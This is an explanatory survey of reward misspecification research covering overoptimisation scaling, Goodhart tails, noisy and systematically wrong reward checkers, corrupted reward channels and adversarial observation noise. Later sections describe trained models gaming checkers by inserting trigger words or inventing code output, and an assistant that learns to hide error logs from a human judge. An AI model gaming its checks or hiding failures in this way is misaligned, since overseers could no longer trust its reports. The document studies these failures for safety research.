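Gao's group never found a clean rule for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, starting from the same simple selection problem as the optimiser's curse. It assumes that the true values of a model's possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and gives no information about the rest, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of those 2M. The best of 2M draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln(2M)) above the mean. Separately, a KL divergence of K limits the gain to σ√(2K). The smaller of the two limits applies.

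The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. If every answer in the data is relevant to the prompt, 600 comparisons allow a gain of up to about 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 comparisons allow about 5.2. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by 37%. In practice, the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

To test this, Aouad's group used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two. It rules out growth in proportion to M, which explained 57%, or to its square root, which explained 80%.

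In the theory, though, too much optimisation pressure does no harm. The gain levels off without falling, because the proxy that Aouad and colleagues construct for their proof is the best possible estimate of each answer's value given the data. This estimate shrinks towards the average where the data is uninformative, so there is no reason to select an answer the data provides no information about. Real reward models, however, give confident scores to answers unlike any in their training data. On this account, a downturn requires both scarce data and a proxy that is more confident than the data justifies.

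### Capability and sudden changes

The size of the language model made little difference to Gao's curves, but earlier the same year Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. They built four reinforcement-learning environments with misspecified rewards and varied the agents' capability in four ways: the size of the model, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained.

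In some cases the change was abrupt. The agents behaved much as intended up to some threshold of capability, but beyond it their behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call these shifts *phase transitions*. They make systems hard to monitor, because a steady trend below the threshold is a poor guide to what happens above it. The paper therefore proposes detecting anomalous policies as a separate task and offers some baseline detectors.

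The three-answer example suggests how both findings could be true. Suppose a weaker model can't produce answer 3 at all. Even hard optimisation then leaves it giving answer 1 every time, for a true value of 0.9. A model that initially produces answer 3 even 2% of the time ends up with a true value of 0.4 under the same optimisation. Extra capability is dangerous if it lets the model score in a new way, and makes little difference otherwise. Gao's larger model may just have been better at writing the same kinds of answers. Gao et al. similarly suggest that a larger model only imitates the human demonstrations more accurately.

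The example also shows that a threshold can occur without any new ability. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.005 raises answer 3's share of all answers from under a quarter to more than two thirds.

### When the tails decide

Without a list of every possible output, one has to reason about how often large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome of heavy optimisation depends critically on the tail of the error distribution. They introduced the distinction between a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which overoptimising is useless, and a strong form, in which it is harmful.

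A numerical example shows why the tail of the error distribution matters so much. Suppose a policy's score is its true value plus an unrelated error. The true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an error larger than x is 1 in x². An error above 10 then occurs about once in a hundred cases, and a true value above 10 about once in 10²³. If a policy scores 10, the score is almost certainly due to error, and the policy is likely to be about average. A policy that scores 2 is likely to be better. Mild selection therefore helps, but very strong selection loses nearly all of that gain.

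That calculation assumes that the error is unrelated to the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi compare the results that hold under this assumption:

- If only the goal has a heavy tail, the proxy stays informative however hard one optimises.
- If neither has a heavy tail, the outcome is benign.
- If only the error has a heavy tail, optimisation ends up useless, and thicker tails make this worse.
- If both have heavy tails, the result depends on which tail is heavier.

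Their own contribution is to drop the assumption, which changes some of the conclusions. In the bell-curve case, a moderate correlation between error and goal changes only how fast the goal improves. In the example with variances of 4 and 1, a covariance of +1 lowers the gain in the goal from each extra point of proxy from 0.8 to about 0.71 points, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1 point. With either covariance, the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest-scoring cases fades to zero. A developer who sees a proxy lose its correlation with quality at the top of the range therefore can't conclude that further optimisation is doing harm.

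In the strong case that Majka and El-Mhamdi construct, where large errors go with a small goal value, a thinner error tail makes the goal collapse faster. If errors above x have a probability of 1 in x², selecting for scores above 100 leaves an expected goal value of about 1/10,000. If the probability is 1 in x³, the expected goal value is about 1/1,000,000, because errors that large occur only where the goal value is even closer to zero. The example is artificial, but it shows that the danger depends on more than the error's tail.

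In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from these theorems that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose system and so nobody can know the tail of the error. They consider the strong form a plausible default for such systems and call for a principled limit on optimisation.

The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. Developers can sample the goal without having a formula for it. If people are able to judge the outputs, developers can ask them to do so at increasing levels of optimisation pressure, and stop when the judgements get worse. Such samples can miss rare failures, and tails consist of rare cases. But the theorems cover particular families of distributions at unlimited pressure, and they don't show that harm is the usual outcome. Here Maier and colleagues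 also rely on the claim that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained.

Heavy tails aren't necessary for harm either. Every number in the three-answer example lies between 0 and 1, but the true value still falls by more than half from its peak.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several features of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, and an objective that mentions only some of them. The paper gives conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective indefinitely drives the person's utility arbitrarily low.

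A two-feature version shows the mechanism. Suppose the delivery robot divides 10 units of effort between speed and careful handling, and the company's true value is ln(speed) + ln(care), but the score counts only speed. With 2 units on speed and 8 on care, the true value is 2.77. Optimising the score moves effort from care to speed. At first this raises the true value, up to 3.22 at an even split, because the robot was too slow. The true value then falls to 2.20 at 9 units of speed and −2.30 at 9.99, and it keeps falling without limit as care approaches zero. Gao and colleagues remark that the curves in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy environments look very similar to their own.

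The result depends on assumptions that can each fail. If speed and care didn't compete for the same effort, the robot would have no reason to give up care. If total carelessness cost the company a fixed amount, such as a refund on every parcel, the loss could not exceed that amount. If the robot physically couldn't go below one unit of care, the damage would end at 2.20. The dispute over real systems is largely about how often the objective omits something important that competes with what it includes and has no lower limit.

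Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting the person update the objective over time as a remedy. Suppose the company inspects the robot each time it has shifted one unit of effort, and then rewards whichever feature it wants more of. The robot moves from 2 units of speed to 5, perhaps overshoots to 6, and goes back. At 6 the true value is 3.18, only 0.04 below the best possible. If the company inspects after every four units instead, the robot swings between 2 and 6 and is sometimes 0.45 below the best. If it waits for eight units, no care is left by the first inspection. An incomplete objective can thus be good enough, as long as someone replaces it before the robot has shifted too much effort.

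Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for reward models. If developers collect fresh labels and train a new proxy k times along the way, the reinforcement-learning curve becomes

R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

and its peak is k times as high and k times as far out. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up. Gao's group expects the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, and it does nothing about the regressional losses contained in a.

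Both versions of the remedy also assume that whoever updates the objective can see what it is missing. If the company learns about broken parcels only months later, it will keep rewarding speed at every inspection.

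## How much noise in the reward signal can learning absorb?

*Reward noise* is error in the score a system receives for what it did. For example, an inspector who checks the right thing, such as whether parcels are intact, can still pass some broken ones and fail some intact ones. How much harm these errors do depends heavily on whether they occur at random or repeatedly affect the same behaviour.

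Much of the recent research concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a common way of training language models on mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, and an automatic checker gives each a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The checker may compare a number with an answer key, or run a program against tests. Training then makes the passing answers more likely.

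A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false negative, in which an exact-match checker rejected a model's answer of 0.028672 because the answer key had the same number written as 448/15625. On 500 maths problems, the paper's rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including one that was little more than a row of empty answer boxes.

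### Why random errors preserve the ranking

Suppose the checker accepts any wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects any right answer with probability ρ₁, whatever the answer looks like. A policy that is right with probability p then has an expected observed reward of

p(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − p)ρ₀ = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)p

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, a policy that is right with probability p has an expected noisy score of 0.1 + 0.7p. A policy that is right half the time scores 0.45, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 0.52. As long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1, the expected score rises with p, so it ranks all policies as an accurate score would, and the policy that maximises it has no regret.

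Noisy rewards increase the amount of data needed. The gap between those two policies shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07 while individual rewards vary about as much as before, so it takes about twice as many checked answers to tell the policies apart with the same confidence. If both error rates were 0.4, the gap would be 0.02 and it would take about 25 times as many.

### Rate or fate?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether noise only slows training down or can change where it ends up. Their central quantity is

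J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

J equals 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, the slope in the formula above. A perfect checker has a J of 1. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and a checker with a negative J is more likely to pass a wrong answer than a right one.

The model treats each line of reasoning on a problem as an arm of a slot machine, which training makes more or less likely. The training method is GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. In the simplest version there are only right and wrong answers, and the share w of wrong answers changes at the rate

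−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. If J is below 0, they take over, and at J = 0 nothing pushes either way. Noise with a positive J therefore affects the rate of learning and not its fate. The same formula implies that a model that never gives a right answer can't improve, because at w = 1 the rate is zero.

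The slowdown can be worse than an estimate based on J. With a perfect checker, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but with any false negatives it shrinks only as 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors tenfold then requires multiplying the training time by ten instead of by about three.

To test the model, Rad's group trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems beforehand. After 1,410 training steps it solved the following shares:

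| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. False positives also did more damage than false negatives at the same J, which the formula may explain. When 87% of answers are wrong, σ is about 0.44 with a false-positive rate of 0.7 and about 0.19 with a false-negative rate of 0.7, so the push towards right answers is less than half as strong with the false positives.

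The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the formula predicts, since the push there should be far weaker than the one that gained 8 points at J = 1. Rad and colleagues suggest that answers that grew too long may be part of the cause. The software cut these answers off and gave them a reward of 0, which added false negatives and lowered J further.

The experiment doesn't show that noisy and clean training end in the same place. After 1,410 steps, the runs with J = 0.3 were still about 5 or 6 points behind, and Rad's group say they are agnostic about the eventual result. The prediction also fails if training includes a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, which these experiments left out. Training then settles where the push from the reward balances the penalty, so a weaker push leaves the model closer to its starting point.

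### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know the error rates, they can try to undo the noise. Cai and colleagues propose two methods. The *backward correction* replaces each observed reward by

(observed reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If a checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, the correction counts a pass as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong answers average 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But the correction divides by 1 minus the sum of the error rates, so when that sum is nearly 1, the corrected rewards become huge and training becomes unstable.

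The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It weights each pass by ρ₁ and each fail by ρ₁ − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The weights average 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which makes right answers more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

Cai's group also ran a test with real errors from a rule-based checker. They estimated the checker's false-negative rate by having a small language model re-examine a sample of the answers it rejected. Across four models, applying the forward correction with this estimate raised the average score on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 41.1% to 43.1%. When a language model was the only checker, the same model averaged 29.6%.

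It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from removing noise. Both corrections only shift and stretch the two possible rewards, and GRPO's standardisation cancels any shift or stretch, so a correction applied before that step has no effect. Cai and colleagues point this out and bypass the standardisation, so their corrected runs differ from the uncorrected ones in both the correction and the lack of standardisation. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

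Another of Cai's tests strengthens this suspicion. The false-negative rate depended on the format of the answer, at 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, and the false-positive rate was 0.2. J was positive for every format, but uncorrected training lowered the average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. Neither correction has any information about which verdicts were wrong, so a difference that large is probably due in large part to the change in normalisation.

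### Wrong answer keys

Other work has found noise considerably more harmful. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a result by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), whose model lost less than 5% in accuracy when trained on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these keys and found that 8 were right. After a larger check with GPT-5 Pro and then manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the data.

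Training on the remaining wrong answer keys gave 9.0% lower accuracy on MATH-500 than training on clean data, with similar losses on other benchmarks. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With wrong keys for half the problems, Zhu and Kang tried five modified training algorithms, including the forward correction with the true noise rates. All five scored 3.1% to 7.3% below training on clean data.

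They found a similar loss with ordinary human mistakes. They corrected 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Across five models, training on the original set gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected set, and the forward correction did not reliably help.

Most of the disagreement comes from two different meanings of noise. Rad's group flipped each verdict independently, so a right answer that failed once could pass the next time. When a problem's answer key is wrong, however, right answers always fail and answers that match the key always pass, so J is negative for that problem even if it is positive on average. If half the problems have wrong keys, training is perfect on one half and goes in the wrong direction on the other. More steps don't fix this, and Zhu and Kang saw no further improvement after their three passes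 through the data.

The wrong answer keys did more harm because they were the model's own earlier mistakes. The model could easily reproduce them, and it earned 149% more reward on them than on the right keys.

With 10% of the keys wrong, the loss was 1.5%, so "destructive" still overstates the effect of a few wrong keys. The loss is real, but many developers would accept it if checking every key were expensive.

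### When one kind of wrong answer keeps passing

A wrong key affects one problem. A *systematic* error in the checker can affect all of them, because it rewards some feature that the model can reproduce anywhere. Suppose a model's answers to a set of problems fall into three kinds:

| | Share of answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 80% |
| Ordinary wrong | 48% | 8% |
| Rare wrong | 2% | 95% |

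The overall false-positive rate is (0.48 × 0.08 + 0.02 × 0.95)/0.5, or about 0.11. J is about 0.69, almost the same as in the random-noise example, but the policy with the highest expected score now gives the rare kind of wrong answer every time.

The formula from the three-answer example in the previous section shows what happens as β falls and the pressure rises:

| β | Right | Ordinary wrong | Rare wrong | J |
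|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 50% | 48% | 2% | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 85% | under 0.1% | 15% | −0.15 |
| 0.05 | 55% | under 0.1% | 45% | −0.15 |
| 0.02 | 1% | under 0.1% | 99% | −0.15 |

J changes because the false-positive rate is an average over whatever wrong answers the model currently gives. Training removes the wrong answers that the checker catches, so those that remain are mostly ones it misses. J measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of J later on. The two corrections don't help either, because the rare kind of answer still gets the highest reward after the rewards are shifted and stretched.

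Egashira and colleagues built errors into a checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained two language models that initially got about 20% of the sums right and reached about 90% with a perfect checker. Random errors and systematic false negatives both delayed learning but hardly affected the final score. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repeated English words that fooled the language detector.

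Systematic false positives were worse. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then passed, which left little to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving. Accuracy also plateaued when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", since a model can open with that word and still solve the problem. It fell to nearly zero when the checker accepted any answer containing "python", because the models began to write code and make up its output.

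The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In one comparison, Egashira's group halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the true value. That lowered the initial false-positive rate but gave a worse result, apparently because the models learned to aim too high or too low.

Their results also qualify the 2% example. Phrases that were rare at the start and went with wrong answers tended to become rarer and did no harm. One reason is that their checker accepted every right answer, so a phrase that always passed had no advantage over a right answer, whereas right answers in the 2% example pass only 80% of the time. The other is that training can reinforce only what the model produces. In a basic policy gradient method, the first push on each kind of answer is its share multiplied by how far its pass rate exceeds the average. This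 is 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17 for right answers and 0.02 × 0.49 = 0.01 for the rare kind. The optimum favours the rare kind, but a training run of ordinary length may never reach it.

When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker at every tenth step, it mostly fixed the plateaus, but the collapsing runs needed it at every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

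### Corrupted reward channels

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study how well a system can do when it doesn't know where its rewards are wrong. Each state has a true reward, and a *corruption function* turns it into the reward that the agent observes. The function can differ from state to state and represent anything from a badly written score to a faulty sensor or an agent's tampering with its own reward. They judge a policy by its largest regret over all the combinations of true reward and corruption that the agent might face.

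If every combination of true and observed rewards is possible, no policy can guarantee doing much better than the worst one. Suppose the delivery robot observes a reward of 1 per step on one street and 0 on another, but the true rewards may be either the same or reversed. The robot observes the same thing in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a share x of its time on the first street, it loses 1 − x per step if the observed rewards are accurate and x if they are reversed. At least one of these losses is a half or more, while the worst possible policy loses 1. Pairing each reward function with its mirror image in the same way proves the general *no-free-lunch* theorem, which states that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

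The theorem is less bleak than it sounds, because some corruptions are more plausible than others. But Everitt and colleagues also show that knowing that only a few states are corrupt doesn't protect an ordinary reinforcement learner, because the highest reward it observes may be in a corrupt state, as with the robot in the loading bay. Choosing at random among high-scoring states reduces this risk, and is the idea behind the quantilisers discussed in a later section.

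Richer information helps more. An ordinary reinforcement learner finds out about a state's reward only by visiting it, so it can't check a corrupt state's reward against anything else. Everitt's group consider agents that can also learn about a state from other sources, such as human demonstrations, stories, or a supervisor's evaluation. If at most q states give corrupt reports, and more than 2q states report on each state, a majority vote finds the true reward. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough. A single report from a state known to be safe also suffices. However, the vote depends on the limit q, and it gives the wrong answer if most of the sources share the same mistake.

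A second source of information can help even when it is very crude. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had language models plan routes through small grid worlds in which the visible reward left out some of what the designer wanted. After each run, the model saw which steps a monitor had marked as dangerous, but not why, and revised a list of written rules for the next round. On a racetrack where the model could exploit the visible reward by going the wrong way round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median true score of 20 with these warnings, compared with −10 when it reflected on the visible reward alone.

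Gallego then added false alarms at random to between 5% and 50% of the safe steps. The monitor never missed a real danger, so its J never fell below 0.5. At the highest noise level, the true score was 15% lower on average across five environments. It did not drop in two of them, but it fell from 41 to 17 in one where a supervisor is sometimes absent. The racetrack score turned negative at 5% false alarms but recovered at higher rates. Gallego suggests that a little noise may mislead the model without making it clear that the warnings are unreliable.

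These figures come from very few runs. In the main experiment, which had no false alarms, the score in the absent-supervisor environment ranged from 17 to 41 across three repetitions, so the drop may be due to chance. The noise was also the easiest kind to filter. One of the model's rules accepted a warning only if it appeared in at least two runs for the same action at the same position. That rule removes many random false alarms, but it would not remove those from a monitor that wrongly flagged the same safe step in every run.

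## What changes when the system, or the person judging it, sees the world imperfectly?

A system can have an accurate score and still misperceive its situation, like the delivery robot that reads 11 as 17. Such observation noise does some harm by itself, and it can also make an otherwise harmless error in the objective seriously harmful.

### Belief states and a faulty alarm

Researchers call a decision problem in which the system can't see the true state a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The standard approach is to keep a *belief state*, which gives a probability to every state the world might be in, based on everything the system has done and observed so far. After an action a and an observation o, the belief in each possible new state s′ becomes proportional to

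P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (old belief in s)

The sum over the old states s predicts the effect of the action. The factor in front gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and rescaling then makes the probabilities add up to 1. A belief state contains all the information from the past that matters for the decision, so a policy can map beliefs to actions.

Suppose a system runs a plant that is in danger 1% of the time, and its alarm is right 95% of the time whether or not there is danger. At any given moment, the probability of a true alarm is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. When the alarm rings, the system should therefore believe the plant is in danger with probability 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 0.16. Most alarms are false because danger is rare.

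Stopping the plant costs 1 and prevents any damage, and damage costs 10. After an alarm, carrying on has an expected cost of 1.6, so the system should stop. If the designer specifies the cost of damage as 5 instead of 10, carrying on seems to cost only 0.8, and the system ignores the alarm. Its true cost rises from 0.064 to 0.1 per period, an increase of more than half.

With a perfect alarm, the same mistake would do no harm, because the system would always be certain of either danger or safety. If it is certain of danger, it should stop whether the penalty for damage is 5 or 10. The two objectives lead to different actions only when the system puts the probability of danger between 0.1 and 0.2.

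The wrong objective changes the decision only if the alarm's accuracy is between about 91.7% and 96.1%. Below that range both objectives lead to carrying on, and above it both lead to stopping, so more noise does not always make the wrong objective more harmful. Adding a second alarm with independent errors also removes the disagreement, because two rings raise the estimated probability of danger to 78%, while one ring and one silence leave it at 1%. If both alarms share the same fault, the second adds no information.

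### Worst-case noise

The update rule assumes that each observation has a fixed probability in each state. An attacker who chooses the errors doesn't follow those probabilities, and a designer may not know them even for an ordinary sensor. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) therefore studies the worst errors possible within a limit. In its model, an adversary shows the agent a false state in place of the true state s. The false state must come from a permitted set B(s), such as all the positions within a GPS receiver's margin of error. The agent chooses its action based on the false state, but the true state determines what happens next.

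For a fixed policy, we can compute the worst adversary and the resulting value. Finding the best policy is harder. Ordinary fully observed problems always have a policy that is best from every starting state and doesn't choose actions at random. Zhang and colleagues proved that neither property is guaranteed with an adversary, at least for policies without memory.

Their example has three states and two actions. Action 2 earns 1 in state 1, action 1 earns 1 in states 2 and 3, and the adversary can disguise any state as any other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy that is best without an adversary has a return of 100, but the adversary can make it choose wrongly every time, for a return of 0. Choosing at random earns 50 on average from every state, because the choices don't depend on the observed state. Always choosing action 1 earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1. Only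 this policy guarantees 100 from state 2, but choosing at random does better from state 1, so no policy is best from every state.

The value an adversary can take away is also bounded by a constant times the largest change that a permitted error can cause in the policy's action probabilities. With rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 19,800, while the highest possible return is 100. The bound is therefore informative only if no permitted error shifts more than about half a per cent of the probability between actions.

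The bound is more useful as a guide to training. Zhang's group added a penalty to several standard training algorithms. For each state the agent visits, the method searches for the permitted error that would change its behaviour most, and penalises that change. The agent learns to act similarly in states it might confuse. These were some of the results for simulated bodies learning to move:

| | Ordinary training: no noise | Random noise | Strongest attack | With penalty: no noise | Strongest attack |
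|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 733 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Random errors did little harm, but errors chosen to mislead the agents removed most of the reward while staying within the same limit. As with noise in the score, an error's size matters less than whether it consistently pushes in a bad direction. Simply training the agents on attacked observations didn't work, and the humanoid's reward fell to 234 or less even without an attack.

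The strongest attack in the table is only the strongest that Zhang's group tried, so the true worst-case reward may be lower. In the video game Pong, they could prove that no change within the limit would alter any of the trained agent's actions. In the more complex game RoadRunner, they could prove this for only about half of the actions. They thought it impossible to certify the total reward in most tasks.

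Later work addressed both gaps. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) noted that the earlier paper gave no explicit algorithm for solving the full problem, and proposed training the agent and a learned adversary in turn. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) is part of newer research on guarantees for a policy's performance rather than for single actions.

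### Robots with cameras and agents with screens

Many current robots use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these models on 40 simulated tasks, with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed runs, but only 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. Covering part of the camera's view reduced success rates most, to about a third of their normal level. Errors in the reported position of the robot's hand reduced them to 39% of normal.

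A high success rate in normal conditions was a poor predictor of success under disturbance. Two of the models succeeded in 95% of undisturbed runs, but one fell to 57% under disturbance and the other to 50%. Tests with only mild disturbances can also hide how badly a model does under stronger ones. The best model overall, π0.5, kept 67% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 36% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur. The overall averages weight every disturbance equally, so they don't predict the failure rate in any particular workplace.

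A model can also appear robust because of a defect, such as ignoring part of its input. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that rewording instructions hurt performance less than most other disturbances, partly because the models relied on the instructions less than expected and took cues from the scene. But models don't ignore language altogether. When Chen and colleagues added a distracting instruction, two of the seven models they tested dropped to almost no successes.

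Training still helps. *RobustVLA* (2025) trained a model further with a penalty on how sharply its outputs change with its inputs, an idea close to the one from 2020. The model averaged a success rate of 82.5% under five kinds of image disturbance. However, this protection seems to be specific to the kind of disturbance used in training. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with changes to the robot's hardware and set-up, and found that training on visual disturbances didn't help with faults that left the camera images unchanged.

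Everyday interference, such as pop-ups, delays and confusing labels, poses a somewhat different problem for agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these agents, mostly running on GPT-5.5, on 207 tasks with 42 kinds of interference. The share of tasks an agent completed at least once in three attempts fell by 14% to 79% of its normal level. People could still complete a sample of the disturbed tasks.

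Interference with the screen's appearance was the least harmful kind, reducing completion by 16%, while interference with timing reduced it by 35%. An agent can read a screenshot perfectly but act on it too late, after a notification has moved the button. In POMDP terms, its belief is out of date. As an example of the skill this requires, *AgentHijack* (2026) describes an agent that realises its window has been closed by accident and reopens it.

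Some agents also behaved less safely. Wu and colleagues measured the share of runs in which an agent avoided every unsafe action and consequence listed for the task. That share fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use, running on Claude Opus 4.8, and from 100% to 54.3% for a phone agent called AppAgent, though there were only 35 phone tasks. GPT-5.5 graded the runs and agreed with human graders on safety in 97% of a checked sample.

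These benchmarks keep the goal fixed and correct. They measure how much noisy perception alone lowers performance, but they don't test whether it makes the effects of a flawed objective worse, as it does in the alarm example.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

People who judge an AI system also have to rely on observations. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand won approval by hovering between the camera and a ball, which made it look as if the hand was grasping the ball. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what reinforcement learning from human feedback produces in such cases.

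In their model, the system sees everything but the human sees only an observation, such as a log file. The human forms a belief about what happened and prefers whichever run has the higher expected return under that belief. Standard training assumes that the human saw everything. If each state always produces the same observation, training therefore maximises how good a run looks:

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

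Suppose the learned policy, which has the highest apparent value, looks better than the truly best policy but has a lower true value. By the formula, it must increase the human's overestimation or reduce the human's underestimation, compared with the best policy. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation*, where a policy looks better because the human overestimates it more. They call the second *overjustification*, where a policy gives up true value and the human underestimates it less.

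One example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards. Installing the driver gives a reward of 1, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed CUDA installation reduces the reward by 5, or by 6 if the assistant hides the error message. CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the human thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

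| | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

A visible failure gives a total of −4. A hidden one gives −5, but the human averages this with the 1 for stopping after the driver and estimates −2. In this example, the assistant therefore learns to hide errors during training unless the human puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6. The reward alone is enough to produce this behaviour, so calling it "deceptive" doesn't imply a plan to mislead anyone.

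For overjustification, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The log normally mentions NumPy only if the installation fails, but the assistant can choose to print a long report of a success, which the human finds annoying. Suppose Python is worth 1, NumPy another 5, and both a failure and a long report cost 1. NumPy also installs successfully half the time. The apparent values depend on how likely the human thinks it is that silence means success:

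| | True value | Apparent value if 10% likely | Apparent value if 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy quietly | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install NumPy with a long report | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The assistant gives a suspicious human unwanted reports, but with a trusting human it skips the work and still gets the credit, which is another case of deceptive inflation. General advice to trust the system more, or less, therefore can't solve the problem.

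### Can a model of the judge's beliefs fix this?

The learning algorithm could instead take the human's limited view into account. Lang and colleagues studied how much this would help if the algorithm had unlimited feedback and knew the human's beliefs perfectly. When several runs produce the same log, the feedback reveals only their average return, weighted by how likely the human thinks each run is. A change to the reward function that leaves all these averages the same cannot be detected from the feedback. The *ambiguity* is the set of all such changes. If it is empty, the feedback determines the return of every run up to a constant.

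In the NumPy example there is no ambiguity. A failed NumPy installation appears in the log whether or not Python is there, so comparing the two cases shows the value of having Python. That gives the return for stopping after Python, and the return for a quiet NumPy installation then follows from the average.

Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two kinds of success, not the value of each. A reward function that gives an enormous value to success with hidden errors would fit all the feedback and would teach the assistant to hide errors.

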